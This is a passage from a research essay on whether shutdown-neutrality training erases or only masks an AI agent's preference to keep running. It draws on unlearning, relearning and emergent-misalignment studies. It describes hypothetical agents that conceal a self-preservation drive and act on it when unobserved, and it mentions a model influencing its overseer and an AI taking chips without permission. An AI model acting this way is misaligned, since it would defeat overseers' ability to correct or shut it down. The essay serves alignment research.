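A neuron's influence was measured by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with that activation. The neuron supports the answer if the result is positive and opposes it if the result is negative. Unlearning can therefore make an answer less likely by reducing support or by increasing opposition. In the gated agent, training increased opposition and left the support in place.

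Yang and colleagues found that opposition generally grew more than support shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". With one of the methods, gradient difference, readouts from some inner layers of Llama-3.2 favored the correct answer over a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. A network that had lost the fact should be right about half the time, so the lower rate is good evidence that the network was using the fact to avoid the answer.

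If opposition is hiding a fact, disturbing the opposition should bring the fact back. Yang and colleagues retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. In the Llama-3.2 model that had unlearned the facts by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to increase the error on the target facts, retraining raised accuracy on those other facts from 0% to 68%. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions also raised accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because the questions had three options, so a model that had started guessing would get about a third right. After the ordinary instructions, Llama-3.2 never scored clearly above a third, and Qwen-2.5 did so in one case, scoring 64% after unlearning by gradient ascent.

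Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes changes in a neuron's opposition from one training step to the next, so unlearning has to work mainly by reducing support. They built it on gradient difference, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

| Accuracy on other forgotten facts after retraining on 10% | Gradient difference | SSIUU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 27.8% | 4.8% |

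SSIUU didn't fully prevent recovery. On a second set of facts, about invented authors, Llama-3.2's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 17.8% after unlearning and by 31.8% after the same kind of retraining. The measure of influence describes the effect of a small change in one neuron, so it may miss what several neurons do together. But SSIUU was designed around that measure and mostly made facts harder to recover, which is some reason to think the measure reflects something real.

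### Recovery through unrelated training

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks whose knowledge is visible in their weights. Each network learns a logical formula made of groups of variables, called "clauses", and should answer yes if every variable in at least one clause is true. After training, certain neurons have large weights on the variables of a particular clause, so a researcher can more or less read the clause off the weights.

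Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make networks stop recognizing one clause. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to recognize the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on material without the clause. The researchers then trained every network for 60 more rounds on only the other clauses, and counted the clause as recovered if the network recognized at least 80% of its examples.

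| How the clause was erased | Median rounds to recovery | Not recovered in 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | – | 100% |

The clauses in these networks had no variables in common. In networks whose clauses did share variables, recovery was more frequent after gradient ascent and task vectors, failing 17% and 0% of the time, but it still failed 94% of the time after distillation. The definition of recovery is a little generous because it counts only correct detections, so a network that had begun to give positive answers too often could also meet it. The absolute-value repair showed that strengthening a response does not always improve it.

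Training on other clauses might bring this one back because the old weights are so close to the new ones that random drift is enough to return to them, or because the training specifically pushes the weights back. To distinguish these explanations, Kodama and colleagues calculated a "parallel fraction" for each neuron and clause. They split the change in the clause's weights during the further training into a part along the line of the change that erasure had made and a part at right angles to it, then divided the length of the first part by the length of the whole later change.

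Suppose erasure lowered each of a clause's four weights by 0.2. If further training raises all four by 0.1, the parallel fraction is 1. If it raises two and lowers the other two by the same amount, the fraction is 0. Changes in random directions would give an average fraction of about 0.42 for a clause with four variables and 0.29 for one with eight. After training on unrelated clauses, the fraction for the erased clause averaged 0.98 or more for both gradient ascent and task vectors. This is hard to explain as random drift, and Kodama and colleagues conclude that the training tends to restore the original encoding.

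This is a reasonable reading, but the parallel fraction can't establish it alone. It is a ratio of lengths, so it doesn't show whether the network moved toward its original state or away from it. In the example, lowering every weight by *another* 0.1 would also give a fraction of 1. After gradient ascent, the fraction for the erased clause was about as high as after the task vector method, even though more than half of the networks failed to recover the clause.

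The fraction was also high for clauses that nobody had tried to erase, typically 0.96 or more after task vectors and unrelated training. One possible reason is that the variables in a clause all do the same job, so any training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. The changes would then lie along the same line whether or not they reversed anything. Reporting the sign and size of the movement back toward the original weights would resolve most of this ambiguity.

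### Cases where removal largely worked

Distillation is the most successful method in these experiments. In Kodama and colleagues' networks with separate clauses, the erased clause stayed erased even when further training included it along with the others. The network did learn the clause when trained on it alone, but this took a median of 17 rounds, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after task vectors. The student network started from random weights, so it had no old encoding of the clause to restore.

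Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found something similar in larger networks. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two nearly agreed. They also trained a network with random initial weights to match those outputs. When they then taught all three Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds.

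This experiment is the closest of these to the comparison between the gated and removed agents. The networks had nearly the same outputs but different histories, and further training revealed a difference between them. They didn't match on every possible input, so a behaviorist could still look for a difference in what they would have done. The result also suggests that neutrality training could leave a preference in place, because imitating a network that never learned Korean is about as demanding a standard as one could set for outputs alone, and a difference still remained.

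Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The students relearned the lost ability much more slowly than their teachers, sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it. The result depended on the teacher. In an arithmetic experiment, the weakest result came from a teacher that still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had lost some of its skill at addition and subtraction. A version that needs less computation adds noise to the teacher's weights, then trains the noisy model to recover the teacher's behavior. At its strongest setting, this used 60 to 80% of the computation of retraining from scratch on filtered data and was as robust.

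Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried to remove abilities without starting from a new network. They suggest that ordinary unlearning stalls because it makes the relevant parts of the network inactive, and training can't find and change parts that no longer affect the output. Their method trains a copy of the model to relearn the ability, uses the copy to identify which weights to change, and changes those weights in the original, skipping changes that would harm other abilities. On models with up to about a billion parameters, it resisted recovery 40% better than an earlier method. The researchers say their tests don't show whether the abilities were gone or only harder to recover.

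If they are right about inactive parts, a gated continuation value could be quite stable. Once the gate had closed completely, neutrality training could not detect the value behind it. Some training methods gradually shrink all weights, which might eventually erase the value, but Samanta and colleagues did not use such a method.

### Traits that survive corrective training

Harmful traits are more like preferences than facts and features are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a harmful trait into GPT-4o and then tried to train it out. They first trained the model to write insecure code, which was already known to make models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

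After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. When instructed to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the original training, it gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three trained models, so 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400. Most of the effect came from two questions. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers.

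One could reasonably take this as evidence that corrective training mostly works, but mixing good and bad examples in the same training was much less effective. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the Python instruction raised the rate to 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions harmlessly, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were malicious.

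Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model was misaligned in some contexts after training on human feedback. All these traits appeared in behavior when someone used the right prompt, so we can say that training had masked them without accepting hidden inner states. The tests also don't show whether the prompt released an intact malicious state in the network or the network had just learned to respond differently to different prompts.

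### From knowledge to preferences

These results make the gated agent a realistic possibility, but they provide little evidence about how likely neutrality training is to produce one. Unlearning is meant to remove information, such as a model's knowledge of Korean, whereas a neutral agent still needs its information about length and has to lose only the push toward longer trajectories. The pressure that weakened feature B probably wouldn't weaken the agent's information about length, because that information is useful to the agent and B wasn't useful for the other outputs. The same pressure might weaken a separate push toward the button if that push made the agent worse at collecting coins.

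A continuation value may also be spread over several habits, as in Carlsmith's "messy" case. It would then be harder to locate than what earlier studies looked for, since Samanta and colleagues knew exactly which input was B, and Kodama and colleagues could find a clause in the weights. Yang and colleagues' method is better suited to a spread-out value because it measures every neuron's influence on an output. But a neutral agent should press the button half the time, so we would expect some of its neurons to support pressing and others to oppose it. Researchers would need to compare each neuron's influence when pressing leads to a longer run with its influence when pressing leads to a shorter one.

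The amount of training also differs, which gives some reason for optimism. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning as soon as accuracy on the celebrity facts had fallen to the level of guessing. Kodama and colleagues' gradient ascent took only 70 steps and hardly changed the direction of the weights. Cullen and colleagues trained their gridworld agents for 100 million timesteps, which gives training many more chances to remove an old mechanism. Their language model, trained on 400 prompts, is more like the unlearning experiments in this respect. Longer training helps only if something still drives changes to the old mechanism after the agent's choices have become even.

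None of these experiments involves anything like the concealing agent. A model's knowledge of where a celebrity was born doesn't give it a reason to hide that knowledge. In the concealing agent, the continuation value helps produce the neutral choices, so researchers who looked for neurons opposing that value might find none and wrongly conclude there was nothing to suppress.

### What an experiment on neutrality training would need

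A direct test would first have to train an agent to value staying in operation. Researchers could reward the agent for staying in operation, sometimes placing the larger coin at the end of the shorter trajectory. They would continue until the agent reliably gave up coins for longer runs and avoided buttons that made shutdown come sooner.

Before neutrality training, while the value still affected behavior, researchers would look for the internal states behind it by changing candidate states and watching what the agent did. A suppressed state is much easier to recognize if they have already seen it active. They would also save a copy of the network, because Samanta and colleagues could restore B's bias only because they had kept the old one.

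The researchers would then train the agent with DReST until it was neutral on boards it had never seen. They could repeat their earlier changes to the network, put back some of its saved weights, and check whether the network's support for longer trajectories had shrunk or its opposition to them had grown. They could also train the agent on something unrelated, such as boards without a delay button, and see whether it began to favor longer trajectories again.

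Researchers would need several kinds of agent for comparison. One should be trained with DReST from the start, with no earlier reward for staying on. Another should have an equally long first stage that rewarded only coins, with the larger coin equally often on either side. A third should be a new network trained to imitate the neutral agent. If only the agent with the instilled value returned to long trajectories after unrelated training, its training history would be the likely cause.

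The direction of any change matters more here than it does for knowledge. Damaging a model usually makes it worse at recalling facts, so it is striking when a fact returns. But a neutral agent is at a midpoint, and almost any damage will push it one way or the other. Its neutrality score would fall equally in both cases, so researchers would have to record how often each agent chose the long trajectory and repeat the experiment with many agents. If chance alone decided the direction, at least 15 out of 20 agents would lean toward long trajectories only about 2% of the time.

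Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A later version of Cullen and colleagues' work extends neutrality training to four newer language models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. In all four, DReST reduced the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown, by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with default training. This is an encouraging result about behavior, but it again compares two kinds of training rather than two stages in the training of one agent. Dubiński and colleagues followed a trait through two such stages, but they tested only the model's answers.

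## What would have to be true for "erased or masked" to have an answer

Suppose researchers instill a continuation value, train it away, and then see the agent go back to favoring long trajectories after a little unrelated training. They still couldn't say whether neutrality training had erased the value or masked it, because the question takes a good deal for granted. It has a clear answer only if six conditions hold:

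1. We know which value we are asking about: longer operation as such, or something that longer operation brings.
2. The agent had that value before neutrality training.
3. We have decided which circumstances count when we ask what the agent would choose.
4. We can tell interventions that reveal a preference from interventions that create one.
5. There is a comparison agent that never had the value.
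6. If internal structure counts, we have a criterion for saying that a state is the same one as before.

### The value, and whether the agent ever had it

An agent might favor long runs because it values continuing to run, or only because long runs bring more coins. Suppose it only wants coins, and neutrality training teaches it to compare coins only between runs of the same length. It no longer favors long runs, but it hasn't lost a continuation value, because it never had one. Researchers could have found this out before training by offering it 3 coins in a short run or 2 in a long one. An agent that only wants coins would take the short run, while one that values the extra time at more than one coin would take the long run.

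People who want something removed from a language model often leave the target just as unclear. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that a request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. Collecting examples doesn't necessarily make the target clearer. A hundred episodes in which an agent stayed on are examples of valuing longer operation, but also of pressing delay buttons and finishing tasks. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a partial set of examples doesn't determine which behavior they are examples of.

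The agent's reward history doesn't establish that it had the value either, since an agent rewarded for staying on may have learned only to press a button. Researchers have to check for the value before neutrality training starts, and use the same account of preference before and after. If they attribute a continuation value to an agent because of its choices, and later look for an internal state and find none, they haven't shown that training removed anything. The agent may never have had such a state, since a lookup table could have produced the same choices.

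An agent that lacked the value before neutrality training could still come out of it with a hidden preference. For instance, it might begin to care about avoiding retraining while it learns what its trainers discourage. That would be worth knowing, but "erased or masked?" would be the wrong question, because the preference formed during training.

### Which circumstances count

A preference concerns what an agent would do in situations it hasn't met. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of words, so on the loosest reading it could do anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can practically produce within a finite budget, which they call its "accessible support". A behavior with a 0.1% chance of appearing in a single attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at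 least once in 1,000 attempts, so whether the model "can" produce it depends on the budget. According to Li and Liu, it also depends on the starting model, how the model's words are sampled and how researchers evaluate the result.

Preferences need a similar limit, and also a restriction on which inputs count. If we tell a model in a prompt that it is terrified of shutdown, it may resist, but the fear came from the prompt. If we count such prompts, nearly every capable language model has masked preferences both for staying on and for stopping.

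The right range of circumstances to consider depends partly on why we are asking. A developer who keeps the network's weights on her own servers may reasonably ignore what the agent would do after a stranger retrained it, but a developer who publishes the weights can't. They could give different answers about identical agents without disagreeing about any fact, as long as each said which circumstances she had in mind.

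### Revealing a preference or creating one

With enough training, any neutral agent will come to favor long trajectories. The size of the intervention may show whether the preference was already there, with a small one revealing it and a large one creating it. Research on language models' abilities gives this suggestion some support, because it often takes surprisingly little training to bring out an ability.

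In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to solve 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K by adjusting only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given level of performance as its measure. Before post-training, models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to perform strongly, but afterward less than a kilobyte could be enough.

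Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so most of what the model needed must have been in the network already. This argument is weaker for preferences, because "favor the longer run" takes very little information to specify. A neutral agent must already detect which run is longer to plan its coin collecting, so it may need only one weight changed to start favoring long runs. Since 26 bytes would be more than enough to create a continuation value from nothing, producing one with a little training is weak evidence that the agent already had it.

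The size of the intervention is also hard to compare across methods and models. Morris and colleagues got their result with reinforcement learning, and supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning brought out substantial reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters, but gave small or negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

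Nor does the end point of the training help. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, trainers reward a model while penalizing it for moving away from the model they started with. Li and Liu give the best policy under this arrangement, which implies that

new odds = old odds × e^(reward advantage / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A neutral agent starts with odds of 1 to 1 for the long trajectory. With a reward advantage of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, its odds become e³ to 1, or about 95%. The formula contains the agent's old outputs and the reward, and nothing about its internals. If the gated and removed agents give the same outputs on every input, successful training takes both to the same policy. At most they differ in how they get there.

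A better criterion is whether the intervention supplies the information that the agent then acts on. Samanta and colleagues partly recovered a silenced feature by restoring its bias, which supplied no information about which inputs contained the feature. They could also recover the old output exactly, as long as the encoder hadn't changed, by restoring the feature's decoder weights as well. But those weights contain a way of recognizing the feature, so the exact recovery is weaker evidence of what the network had kept than the partial recovery is.

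By this criterion, rewarding an agent for long trajectories doesn't count as merely revealing a preference for them, because the reward distinguishes long from short. Training it on boards without a delay button doesn't make that distinction. If the agent then presses buttons that lengthen the run and avoids buttons that shorten it, the direction of that preference came from the agent. Even so, a network's weights can drift into a new preference by accident, and researchers can't tell how likely that is from a single agent.

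### The comparison agent

Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability can score exactly the same as a model without it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and presents a measure meant to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one. The measure scores the model on each training example just before the model learns from it, then adds up how much worse those scores are than the finished model's performance on new examples.

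Suppose a neutral agent is trained on examples that teach it to choose the long trajectory. It starts at 50%, so its error on the first example is 1 bit, whatever is inside it. Suppose its final error is 0.1 bits. If its errors on successive examples are 1, 0.4 and then a steady 0.1, its total excess over the final error is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 bits. If another agent's error stays at 1 bit for ten examples before falling to 0.1, its total excess is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. Both agents have the same starting and final error, but the second had to learn much more from the examples.

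Donoway and colleagues report that teaching models a skill beforehand, such as multiplication written in a different notation, cut the information needed to learn the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The result is convincing because they compared models with and without the earlier lesson. They also say that their measure depends on the training algorithm, covers only supervised fine-tuning and reveals nothing about a model's internal representations, so it couldn't establish on its own that an agent has a preference.

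Researchers in machine unlearning have a stricter standard of comparison, which grew out of laws that let people have their data deleted. They compare the model with one trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, retraining could produce many different models. As Yoon and colleagues explain, unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining does. That is rarely achievable for large models, so most researchers settle for something approximate. One popular version requires, for every set *R* of possible models,

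Pr(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in R) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped, where ε and δ are small numbers. For example, suppose 10% of retrained agents lean toward long trajectories. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, between about 8% and 12% of the unlearned agents may do so.

A model that says nothing about the forgotten material can still fail this standard. Yoon and colleagues note that a retrained model may still get some questions about that material partly right, so a model that refuses every question seems to have forgotten more but matches the retrained model less well. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) turns the comparison into a game in which an adversary tries to tell the unlearned model from a control model. The outcome must depend on what the adversary is allowed to do. An adversary who could only give the gated agent inputs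 would lose if its gate always held, but one who could inspect the network's internals might win.

For an agent with a continuation value, the matching comparison is an agent that goes through the same DReST training but never received the earlier reward for staying on. Until we know how much training this second agent would need to acquire the preference, we can't say definitely what it means to call the first agent's preference "close to the surface", or to say that "a little" training brings it back. What the first agent prefers doesn't depend on whether anyone has built the second.

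The unlearning standard still doesn't quite measure whether a preference is gone, because an agent may fail to meet it for some other reason. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorized examples of mathematical reasoning, which can no longer reproduce them but has kept the general skill they taught. Similarly, an agent once rewarded for long runs might have learned to plan further ahead, and might keep doing so after its continuation value had disappeared.

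An agent can also meet the standard and still have the preference, if the comparison agent learned it from other data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to recognize shapes, whose developers want to remove two circles and a star from its training. A model retrained without those three items can't recognize the star, but it still recognizes the circles because many other circles remain in the data. They call this "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behavior, where the right comparison is a model that never saw any example of it.

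A gridworld agent starts from random weights, so researchers can control everything it learns and build either kind of comparison. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about staying alive, in novels, medical advice, war reporting and biology textbooks. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that developers may be unable to specify every training example of a behavior, and concern for survival seems a particularly bad case. Lee and colleagues could train a model that had never learned Korean because English and Korean text are easy to separate, but text that expresses concern for survival is not so easy to pick out. If developers did manage to filter it all out, the model would know so little about people that it might be slow to acquire a continuation value simply because it understood text poorly.

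So a language model may have no clean comparison agent. Researchers could still compare two copies of the same pretrained model, only one of which was rewarded for staying on. They could learn from this what the reward stage left behind, but not whether neutrality training had erased a preference that both copies got from pretraining. To learn that, they would have to find the preference at work in the pretrained model and follow it through the training.

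### An invented example: 40 updates and 400

The numbers in this example are invented. Trainers once rewarded an agent for staying on, then used DReST to make it neutral. When they reward long trajectories again, the agent regains a preference for them after 40 weight updates. A comparison agent, trained with DReST from the start, acquires the same preference after 400. The first agent needs 360 fewer updates, or 90% fewer.

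Researchers already use savings like this to judge unlearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) cites earlier studies that timed how many seconds a model took to relearn what it had forgotten, and proposes a measure based on how the relearning converges. If the gap between 40 and 400 held across many pairs of agents, it would be strong evidence that the two kinds of agent differ internally even though they made the same choices. The developer would also have a practical reason to avoid rewarding long runs, even briefly, in any later training.

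We don't yet know whether the reward for staying on caused the difference, because the first agent also had more training overall. Suppose a second comparison agent had an equally long first stage that rewarded only coins, and needed 70 updates. Then 330 of the 360 saved updates would be due to experience that had nothing to do with staying on, and only the other 30 could be due to the reward for staying on. Researchers should also try training the first agent to prefer *short* trajectories. If that took 40 updates too, the agent would be quick to learn either preference, and its speed would be no reason to think it secretly had one of them.

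Even if the whole saving came from the old reward, that wouldn't show the agent had the preference all along. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian much faster than someone who speaks only English, but she doesn't know Italian before she starts.

The same thing can happen in a simple network. Suppose one part detects longer trajectories with strength *a*, and a connection of strength *b* carries its signal to the button, so the push toward pressing is *a* × *b*. Neutrality training has reduced *b* to 0, and later training changes only *b*. Each update changes *b* in proportion to *a*, because changing *b* affects the push more when the signal is stronger. The push therefore grows in proportion to *a*². If one network's detector is about 3.2 times as strong as another's, it learns ten times as fast and needs, for example, 40 updates instead of 400. Before the retraining, neither network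 had any push toward the button, blocked or unblocked.

A masked preference can also be no faster to relearn than an erased one. Suppose a network has two paths that carry the signal for a longer trajectory and cancel out, with weights of 3 and −3, while a second, otherwise identical network has both weights at 0. At each step, ordinary gradient training adds the same amount to each weight in both networks, because that amount depends only on the signal and the error, which are the same in both. The two networks therefore come to favor long trajectories after the same number of updates. But if the −3 path is cut before training, the first network favors long trajectories at once, while cutting the same path in the second changes nothing. Ease of relearning is evidence about how a network is built, and it needs support from other tests before it becomes evidence of a preference.

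### When a state is the same one as before

Anyone who thinks that masking means an internal state has survived needs to say what makes a later state the same state as the earlier one. Someone who identifies preferences with choices can ignore this condition.

Requiring identical weights would be too strict a test. If we reorder the units in a layer along with their connections, the weights move but the network computes exactly what it did before. Networks with quite different weights can also do much the same job. When Kodama and colleagues used distillation to remove a clause, the new networks' weights were on average at about right angles to the originals, but the networks could still recognize the clauses they were meant to keep.

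The criterion needs to require both that the later state does the old state's job, or would if nothing interfered, and that it developed from the old state without a gap. The first condition alone would be too lenient. Suppose neutrality training destroys a continuation value and, a year later, other training builds a new one that responds to the same boards and has just as strong an effect. We wouldn't say the agent had a masked preference during the year in between. Researchers could check for continuity by saving copies of the network throughout neutrality training and testing the state in each copy.

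### Verdicts on four agents

Besides the removed, gated and concealing agents, there could be an "inert" agent that is neutral on every possible input. The quantity that once drove its choices still rises when a longer trajectory is available, but it no longer affects anything. We can suppose the gated agent's gate also holds on every input, but the quantity still influences what the agent attends to and how it plans. The concealing agent would head for the button if evidence convinced it that nobody was watching.

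| Agent | Pattern of choice | Disposition | Internal state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Erased | Erased | Erased | Erased |
| Gated | Erased | Disputed | Masked | Erased for Dennett, unsettled for Lewis |
| Concealing | Masked | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| Inert | Erased | Erased, on most versions | Erased | Erased for Dennett, unsettled for Lewis |

The accounts agree that the concealing agent's preference is masked, because the agent meets each account's requirements. They disagree if no evidence could ever convince the agent. A strict behaviorist then has to say that the preference is gone, a representationalist still says that it is masked, and dispositionalists and interpretivists are divided.

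The dispute about the gated agent is different because more facts wouldn't settle it. Two people could have a complete diagram of the network and still disagree about whether to look at the gate's output or at what is behind the gate, and dispositionalists would still disagree about intrinsic masks. If even one possible input got past the gate and sent the agent to the button, supporters of all four accounts could agree that the preference was masked.

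The representationalist's main reason for attributing a preference doesn't apply to the inert agent. A dispositionalist who accepts intrinsic masks may still attribute one if removing some part of the network would let the quantity control behavior again. As with the gated agent, Lewis's view gives no settled answer, because the answer depends on whether we compare the agent with its earlier self or with other agents that had the same training.

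### Partial answers and conflicting tests

Neutrality training might partly erase a preference and partly mask it. If it reduces the weight on the old path from 3 to 1 and adds an opposing path of −1, then the complete answer is that two-thirds of the old push is erased and the remaining third is masked. Real networks usually won't divide so cleanly. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the share of the performance gap that training closes rises along a smooth curve as the number of trained parameters grows, so no obvious point on the curve separates latent abilities from absent ones.

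An agent might also have the preference only in some contexts. It could be neutral when it works on code but try to keep running when it manages a long research project. A concealing agent, by contrast, has the preference everywhere but acts on it only where that seems safe. To tell them apart, researchers could change the agent's beliefs about who is watching while keeping the task the same. By Thornley's standard, neither agent satisfies POST, which allows no exceptions. So there can be a clear answer to whether an agent satisfies POST even when there is none to whether it still has the preference.

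It is uncertain whether a preference could stay confined in this way. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, two writers discuss an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. One thinks it must have learned a very general habit of noticing what it lacks and going to get it, so it would probably also think of taking computer chips without permission. The other thinks it might have learned to combine useful research habits so well that it seems to pursue a goal, without applying those habits to stealing chips, even if it knew how. If the first writer is right, a continuation value in one context would probably spread to others as the agent became more capable. If the second is right, there might be nothing more to say than that the value is present in some contexts and absent in others.

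Different tests can also give conflicting results about the same agent. The two simple networks above are an example.

| Network | After someone cuts one path | After new reward for long trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths, with weights of 3 and −3 | Favors long trajectories if the negative path is cut | Learns no faster than a network with both weights at 0 |
| Strong detector, no connection to the button | Stays neutral | Learns ten times as fast as a network with a weaker detector |

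Researchers who used only the first test would find a preference in the first network but not the second, and those who measured only relearning would find the reverse. Here the first test deserves more trust, because it exposes a push that already exists, whereas retraining can create a new one. In larger networks, researchers may not find a path they can cut without damaging everything else, and then they may have no good way to decide between conflicting results.

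### Unanswered, vague and empty

Sometimes the question has an answer that nobody has found yet. For example, nobody knows whether the DReST language model that influenced its overseer in 47% of prompts was willing to give up coins for longer runs, but it is clear what would count as finding out. Many questions about a concealing agent are like this. They are meaningful even though they may be extremely hard to answer, especially if the agent is good at recognizing tests.

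The question is vague when we know the relevant facts but they fall near a boundary that nobody has drawn. One example is an agent whose old push has shrunk by 97%. Another is an internal state that has gradually changed from detecting longer runs to detecting larger coins. We can draw a boundary for some purpose, for instance by counting a leftover push as erased if it would change fewer than one choice in a thousand. A different boundary would suit a different purpose, and further experiments wouldn't show that either was correct.

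The question is empty when it assumes something false, as it does when asked about an agent that never had a continuation value. It is also empty when we already know every fact that could answer it. If we have defined exactly what counts as a preference, and we know how the agent would choose on every input, how its network works and how it came to be that way, then nothing is left to find out about whether it really wants to keep running, unless we are asking something further, such as whether the agent *feels* any longing.
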